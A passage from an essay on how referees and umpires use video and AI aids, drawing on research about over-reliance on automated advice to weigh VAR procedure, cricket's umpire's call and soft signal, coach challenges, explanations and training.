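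An aid may also favour one answer over another. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They had advice from two versions of an AI, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. An AI trained on too many dengue cases tends to diagnose dengue too often, so its "dengue" answers deserve less trust than its "cold" answers. The balanced version helped people rely on the AI when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong, while the biased version disrupted their ability to do so. A referee would face the same problem with a VAR who gave handball too often but was careful about red cards.

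Users may also change their own threshold in response to an aid, as tennis umpires seem to have done when they began calling more close balls in. Whether this change helps depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Almog and colleagues calculated how much an organiser should pay for a review system. If all uncorrected mistakes are equally bad and corrections cost nothing, the organiser should pay about 32% more than a calculation that ignores the umpires' response would suggest. But if a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call, the response makes the system worth less.

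### Why people fall short of the best combination

People rarely do as well with an aid as they would if they weighed its advice perfectly.

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) had participants judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Participants did better with the aid but still fell well short of the ideal. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports a similar shortfall when people searched X-ray images of luggage.

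In the dot experiments, adding a confidence level to the aid's answer made little difference. The same could happen in football, because a VAR's saying how sure he is helps only if the referee adjusts his decision accordingly.

One explanation is that people adjust in the right direction but not far enough. When the aid indicates "blue", they require less evidence to answer blue than they otherwise would, but still more than they should. For example, someone with a sensitivity of 1.5 is right 77% of the time alone. With an aid that is right 93% of the time, he would be right 93.5% of the time if he adjusted perfectly. If he moved his threshold only half as far as he should, he would be right 91.2% of the time, which is worse than copying the aid.

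He also errs in both directions. In 100 judgements, he overrules the aid about eight times, and in five of those the aid is right. He also accepts about four of its seven mistakes. Someone who adjusted perfectly would overrule it only about twice.

Making only half the ideal adjustment hardly matters with a poor aid. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, the same person scores 77.9%, compared with a best possible 78.1%. Bartlett and McCarley found roughly this pattern in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, which tested aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved participants' performance, but the worst did not. Yet *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis from the same university, reports that people came closer to the ideal as the aid got worse. This is because the best thing to do with a nearly useless aid is to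 ignore it, which is easy, and not because people had become better at using it.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) supports this pattern. In the study, 127 people made easier or harder judgements with better or worse aids. They consistently fell short of the ideal, and they used the aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them tended to help when the person was the better judge and to hurt when the AI was. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence of how people would work with the AI systems of 2026.

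Later studies are consistent with the review's main result. Most of Caplin and colleagues' participants did better with the AI's help but still did worse than the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky compared ways of dividing up the work, and the best was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, who also saw its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases. In radiology, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve accuracy on average, although the AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists. Martin's half a point comes from data collected in the same research programme but uses a different measure of accuracy.

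Premier League referees seem to do a little better than this. By the panel's counts, they made six fewer mistakes over four seasons than they would have made by always following the VAR's advice. That may be because a referee sees the footage behind the advice and is about as good as the VAR at judging fouls. But the margin is small, and it depends on nine "right" rejections, some of which may be misclassified.

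## Changes to procedure, display and training

Most proposed remedies only make officials more or less willing to change a call, which reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both errors requires officials to get better at telling which calls are wrong.

### A higher bar for changing a call

In the 79th minute of Brighton's match against Aston Villa in August 2026, Villa's McGinn stepped into Osman in the penalty area without playing the ball. The referee gave no penalty and the VAR didn't intervene. According to the Premier League, the panel voted 4–1 that it should have been a penalty, but 3–2 that the mistake was not clear and obvious. So at least two members thought the referee should have given a penalty but that the VAR was right not to intervene.

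BBC Sport lists 29 on-field mistakes from 2025/26 that the panel thought fell below the threshold for intervention, one more than the season before. The panel found fewer errors, 25, in video review itself. But lowering the threshold to catch those 29 mistakes would also have sent referees to look at many correct calls.

In the earlier illustration, moving the VAR from the middle threshold to the lenient one catches 11 more wrong calls in 1,000, but also flags 37 more right ones. If referees accepted 73% of wrong recommendations, as they have in the Premier League, they would overturn about 27 correct calls and fix 11 mistakes. If they accepted only 15%, as in Israel, they would overturn about 6 and fix about 10. If overturning a correct call is as bad as leaving a wrong one, the lenient threshold is better only when referees accept fewer than about 30% of wrong recommendations. Referees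 might become warier if they knew that VARs were flagging weaker cases, but those cases would also be harder to judge.

Raising the threshold for intervention has a drawback too. The strict VAR flags 8 fewer correct calls than the middle one but misses 21 more wrong ones. At English acceptance rates, this prevents about 6 correct calls from being overturned, so the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if overturning a correct call is at least 3.5 times as bad as leaving a mistake.

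The Premier League's record can't settle the matter, because nobody changed the bar while holding everything else constant.

| Season | Wrong recommendations | Missed interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 15 | 27 |
| 2023/24 | 6 | 25 |
| 2024/25 | 7 | 13 |
| 2025/26 | 5 | 20 |

Wrong recommendations and missed interventions were both much lower in 2024/25 than in 2022/23, which suggests that VARs had become better at judging incidents. If they had only become more reluctant to speak up, wrong recommendations would have fallen but missed interventions would have risen. The change in the last season looks more like a stricter threshold, though the numbers are small enough that it could be due to chance.

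Panel members also disagree about how bad a mistake has to be before the VAR should intervene. When Newcastle's Dan Burn stood on the foot of Brentford's Dango Ouattara, all five thought it was a penalty, but two thought the VAR was right not to intervene.

The high bar for changing a call applies twice, first when the VAR decides whether to recommend a review and again when the referee decides at the monitor. English referees seem to have changed calls once they thought them about 43% likely to be wrong, so VARs have mostly been the ones applying the high bar. If referees had required 75% and judged the advice equally well, they would have accepted about 15 of the 33 wrong recommendations over four seasons instead of 24, but rejected about 19 of the 418 right ones instead of 3. That would be an improvement only if wrongly changing a call is nearly twice as bad as leaving an error uncorrected.

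### What cricket kept and what it dropped

Cricket has protected the umpire's first decision in two ways, and gave one of them up in 2023.

A batter is out leg before wicket (lbw) if his leg stops a ball that would have hit the stumps, the three posts behind him, subject to conditions about where the ball bounced and struck him. If a player asks for a review, a tracking system predicts where the ball would have gone. Under the rules as of March 2022, set out in *Umpire's Call explained*, the umpire's original decision stands, whether out or not out, if the system predicts that half of the ball or less would have hit the stumps.

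Anil Kumble, who then headed the cricket committee of the International Cricket Council (ICC), defended this rule partly because the technology has to make a prediction. Consistent with this, there is no "umpire's call" for where the ball bounced, since the cameras recorded that. If the ball struck the batter three metres or more from the stumps, the original decision stands because the prediction is less reliable over that distance. This is better than a single strict standard for overturning any decision, because it protects the umpire's decision more where the aid is less reliable.

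The width of the band is harder to defend. A "not out" can stand even if the system shows the stumps overlapping 3 cm of the ball's roughly 7 cm width. Suppose the system shows an overlap of 2 cm. If its errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm, the measurement alone gives a 98% chance that the ball would have hit. If the standard deviation is 4 cm, the chance is 69%. A band designed only for measurement error would extend to both sides of the stumps' edge. But when the system shows the ball missing by a millimetre, the batter is not out even if the umpire gave him out, although that prediction is as uncertain as one of an equally narrow hit.

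Kumble was stating a principle, and he gave no count of the errors that the rule prevents or leaves standing.

The second protection, the "soft signal", applied to catches. When the umpires on the field couldn't tell whether a fielder had caught the ball cleanly, they had to signal their own opinion before asking the television umpire. Wisden explains that cricket introduced the signal because television umpires were ruling out catches when the replays were inconclusive. According to ESPNcricinfo's *ICC scraps soft-signal rule for contentious catches*, the television umpire then needed conclusive evidence to overturn the signal, whether or not the umpires on the field had a clear view.

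The old rule gave the umpire's signal the same weight whether it was a guess or a good judgement. Suppose the replay footage is three times as likely if the ball touched the ground as if the catch was clean. If an umpire who gets 90% of such catches right has signalled "out", the chance that the catch was clean is still 75%. If he gets only 55% right, which is close to guessing, the chance is 29%. The old rule would have left the batter out in both cases.

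Television umpires didn't always seem to follow the soft signal, either. In January 2023 one of them disallowed Simon Harmer's catch, which would have dismissed Australia's Marnus Labuschagne, although the replays were "inconclusive at best", according to The New Daily's *International Cricket Council scraps ‘unnecessary’ soft signal for umpires before WTC final* (2023). The ICC abolished the signal that June. This should make guesses less likely to stand after review, but it could bring back the problem the signal was supposed to solve.

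Football's rule resembles cricket's soft signal, because the referee must decide even when players have blocked his view, and his decision stands unless it is clearly wrong. He could instead say at once how well he saw the incident. The VAR would then need stronger evidence to overrule "I had a clear view and he played the ball" than "I couldn't see the contact". If referees judged their own view accurately, this could reduce both errors, but so far it is only an argument.

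### Who asks for the review

Football Video Support (FVS), a cheaper system that FIFA is promoting, has no VAR, and the head coach asks for a review. Goal's *Managers to challenge referees' decisions in EFL Trophy trial* reports that the English Football League will try it in 15 EFL Trophy ties from January 2027. Each manager gets two reviews and keeps any that succeed. The referee watches the replays himself, with an operator's help.

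Goal reports that the referee will not apply a "clear and obvious" threshold, but FIFA's *Football Video Support moving forwards and gaining global momentum* (2025) describes the system as one for possible clear and obvious errors. Both could be right if FIFA is describing what a coach may challenge and Goal is describing how the referee decides. The English trial may also have its own rules.

Coaches' challenges remove most of the pressure on a referee to defer, but also most of the information that made deferring to a VAR sensible. A referee is unlikely to over-trust a coach who wants the call changed, so he will have to judge the footage for himself. Baseball players were right in about half of their challenges. If coaches do as well, and the referee has the sensitivity of 1.8 estimated for English referees, he will wrongly change about 9 correct calls and wrongly keep about 9 incorrect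 ones in 100 challenges. If he obeyed VARs who were right 93% of the time, he would make only 7 mistakes in 100 recommendations.

The larger problem is likely to be mistakes that nobody challenges, which were common in both tennis and baseball. A coach might also run out of challenges. Goal suggests that in a 2–2 draw at Arsenal, Manchester City's manager could have challenged Jurrien Timber's hair pull on Jeremy Doku, but might have had no challenges left when Viktor Gyokeres handled the ball in stoppage time. Soccerscene's *FIFA trialling Video Support challenge technology* says that under the original plan, the fourth official would check every goal even without a challenge. This would catch some mistakes but not a missed penalty.

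Coaches may also challenge for tactical reasons. Placar's *Inglaterra testará desafio de arbitragem para técnicos em janeiro* reports a fear that teams will use challenges in added time just to interrupt an opponent's pressure. A referee should give such a challenge almost no weight as evidence of a mistake.

There is little evidence from matches yet. FIFA counted about 200 matches with FVS in Italy's third division by October 2025. The chairman of its referees committee, Pierluigi Collina, found the first results encouraging, but FIFA's announcement contains no success rates. A majority of clubs in England's second tier opposed introducing the system, according to Bernama's *English Second Tier Clubs Rejects VAR Variant* (2026).

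The EFL Trophy trial is too small to measure the success rate of challenges precisely. If its 15 ties produce 45 challenges and half succeed, the 95% confidence interval will run from about 35% to 65%. The success rate also won't show how many mistakes went unchallenged. To count those, a panel would have to review every important incident, including the unchallenged ones.

### What the referee sees and hears

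A league could also leave VARs in charge of recommending reviews but change what happens at the monitor. The case for the changes below rests on laboratory findings and argument, because nobody has tested them with referees in a controlled comparison.

The VAR could begin by showing the referee the whole move at normal speed. At Chelsea, this would have shown Rob Jones how Rodrigo Muniz turned before his boot landed. Since the order of slow and normal clips hardly mattered in the English experiment, most of the benefit would probably come from the extra seconds of build-up. Those seconds could prevent either error by showing that a contact was accidental or that a player had lined up his opponent.

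Showing every angle would correct for the VAR's choice of the most incriminating one, but eight six-second clips would take 48 seconds, about as long as the average total VAR delay per Premier League match in 2025/26. A quicker method would be to show two clips side by side, the one that best supports changing the call and the one that best supports keeping it.

Hiding the VAR's opinion is harder, because a referee invited to the monitor can already infer most of it. To prevent this, VARs would have to send referees to review correct calls too, stopping matches just to hide their opinion. A referee who never learned the VAR's opinion would also lose advice that is usually right.

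The referee could watch the replay before hearing the VAR's opinion. The VAR would first say only where to look, such as "the goalkeeper's left arm". The referee would describe what he saw, and then the VAR would say whether he thought it was a foul. IFAB already tells VARs to describe what the replays show, so this would mainly change the order of the conversation. The referee's judgment would depend less on the VAR's, so their agreement would be better evidence that the decision was correct.

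IFAB also allows a referee to visit the monitor to help "sell" a factual decision, especially a crucial one late in a match. This might calm the players, but it doesn't improve accuracy. A referee who sometimes goes to the monitor only to show that he agrees with the video assistant may find it harder to treat his next visit as a real decision.

### Showing or allowing for measurement error

For offside, a remedy has to deal with errors in the measurement itself. The Premier League's thicker lines already give attackers a tolerance band.

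Suppose the standard deviation of the measurement errors is 3 cm and the band is 5 cm wide. Without the band, officials would wrongly penalise half of the attackers who were exactly level. With it, they would penalise about 5% of them. But they would also miss half of the attackers who were 5 cm offside, compared with about 5% without the band. The band only moves the threshold, so reducing both errors would require better measurement.

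Football could leave very close offsides to the assistant referee's first decision, as cricket does with close lbws. This makes sense only if that decision is informative at such small margins. Suppose the system measures an attacker as 2 cm offside, which makes it 75% likely that he was offside, and the assistant is right about 55% of such calls. The probability rises to 78% if the assistant flagged and falls to 71% if not. The assistant's decision changes the probability so little that it shouldn't settle the call.

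A broadcaster could show the margin of error on screen, as Collins and Evans wanted in tennis, which would help viewers understand why a close decision was uncertain. It would help the referee less, because the referee doesn't use the number to make a decision. Even people who do have a decision to make may not use such information well, since adding a confidence level made little difference in Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments. A tolerance band works without anyone having to interpret the uncertainty during a match.

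### Explanations

An explanation gives a person a way to check the advice, but it can also make bad advice more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they rejected fewer correct answers but accepted more wrong ones.

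More recent work suggests that explanations help when people can check them easily. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. In another study it cites, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw all of it.

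VARs could reduce both over-trust and under-trust by giving reasons that the referee can test against the replay. For example, a referee who is told that the defender never touched the ball can look for the touch, whereas saying that the tackle was excessive mostly repeats the VAR's conclusion.

Engineers are also developing software that recognises fouls. *Towards AI-Powered Video Assistant Referee System (VARS) for Association Football* (2024), from the University of Liège, reports that its system correctly identified the type of foul in 50% of cases and the right punishment in 46%. These results are better than they sound because both tasks have several possible answers, but a referee would be unwise to copy the system's decisions.

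*Enhancing Football Refereeing with AI* reports an experiment in which referees judged 25 incidents from three angles. There were 20 referees in each of four conditions: no help, help with every incident, help only when the system was confident, and help on request. Referees with help were more accurate, faster and more confident, and they agreed with one another more often.

These results, from a short abstract, don't separate the cases in which the system was right from those in which it was wrong, so the referees could have become more accurate overall while accepting more bad advice. Their greater agreement is also ambiguous, because referees who all copied the same mistake would agree perfectly.

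The same team's *X-VARS* (2024) describes a version that explains its decisions and answers questions. Its decisions mostly stayed the same even when someone asked a leading question, such as whether a defender should get a red card for a foul that didn't deserve one. This is useful because software that agreed with every suggestion would confirm a referee's mistakes. But the referees in the experiment used the version that gives no explanations, so the results don't show whether explanations would help them resist bad advice.

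### Deciding before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to stop people from accepting advice automatically. An AI helped participants choose which ingredients to replace in meals. Some had to choose before they saw its suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These "cognitive forcing" methods reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it.

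People also disliked the most effective methods. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental effort, worsen performance and reduce trust.

*AI Watchdog*, however, reports that three such methods failed to reduce bias when 373 participants used AI recommendations to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods failed particularly among participants with a low "need for cognition", who are less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking.

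Football has used this remedy from the start, and English referees still accepted 73% of wrong recommendations, so it is not enough by itself. Any attachment it creates to the first call seems weak.

Methods that only slow people down need more caution. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests extra clicks and disclaimers, which can reduce reliance on AI. But people who rely less on an aid may also reject more of its good advice. If an aid is right 93% of the time and its users accept 10 percentage points less of both its correct and its incorrect advice, they will make 0.7 fewer wrong acceptances and 9.3 more wrong rejections per 100 recommendations.

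A referee could state the best case for his original call before he changes it. For Josh King's goal, Jones would have had to consider whether Muniz had just put his foot down as he turned. This step might stop some referees from wrongly accepting the video referee's advice, but it might also give a stubborn referee reasons to keep a wrong call. A trial would have to count both kinds of error.

### Practice with bad advice

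In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey asked whether people check an aid more carefully after seeing it fail. Their 24 participants managed a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw it make wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could make mistakes. Those who saw the wrong diagnoses later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, but still not all of it.

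The experiment was small, and more checking doesn't guarantee better decisions. Still, this kind of practice would suit referees, who each receive a wrong recommendation only once every two or three seasons. A trainer could show them incidents with a mix of good and bad recommendations, then tell them which were which. This might improve discernment, since Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct for an AI's misleading confidence.

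Trainers would have to choose the proportion of bad recommendations carefully. If only 7% were wrong, as in Premier League matches, a referee would have to watch about 700 incidents to see 50 bad recommendations. A course in which half were wrong would be quicker, but it could teach him to expect the same error rate in a real match.

Suppose Premier League referees had believed for the last four seasons that half of all VAR recommendations were wrong. If their ability to judge the footage had stayed the same, and they had considered accepting a wrong recommendation as bad as rejecting a right one, they would have accepted about 6 wrong recommendations instead of 24, but rejected about 77 right ones instead of 3. Trainers should therefore tell referees how often VARs are wrong in real matches, and score them on accepting right recommendations as well as rejecting wrong ones.

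### Leaving factual decisions to machines

If a machine's ruling is final, officials cannot wrongly reject it, but incorrect rulings still do harm because nobody on the pitch can overrule them. This is usually a worthwhile trade-off for measured offsides, since a referee's opinion adds little to the measurement.

Who would notice a failure is less clear. In January 2026, Manchester City's Carabao Cup semi-final against Newcastle stopped for five minutes because the semi-automated offside system couldn't distinguish the ball, according to FourFourTwo's *Six new VAR rules fans will love and hate*. The review eventually ruled out Antoine Semenyo's second goal because Erling Haaland was offside. A system that visibly fails to produce an answer is safer than one whose failure looks like a ruling, as it did with Sheffield United's missing goal and at Wimbledon.

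Goal-line technology could send a separate signal when players hide too much of the ball. The referee would then know to ignore the lack of a goal signal, and the VAR would know to check the replay. At other times, both could still trust that no signal means no goal.

A wrong measurement that looks normal is harder to catch. If a badly adjusted camera moved every offside line by 5 cm, nobody in the stadium could see it. Players' complaints wouldn't reveal the error, because players also complain about correct decisions. The league would have to compare the system's measurements regularly with independent ones under match conditions, because the equipment that missed Sheffield United's goal had passed its test before kick-off.

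Officials also need to be able to take over when the system stops working, but baseball's minor-league umpires became less accurate after working with automated calls. Assistant referees could stay in practice by making their own offside decision before they receive the system's answer. These decisions would also help catch large errors by the system. If an experienced assistant with a clear view flags a player whom the system places two metres onside, the VAR should check the footage before play restarts.
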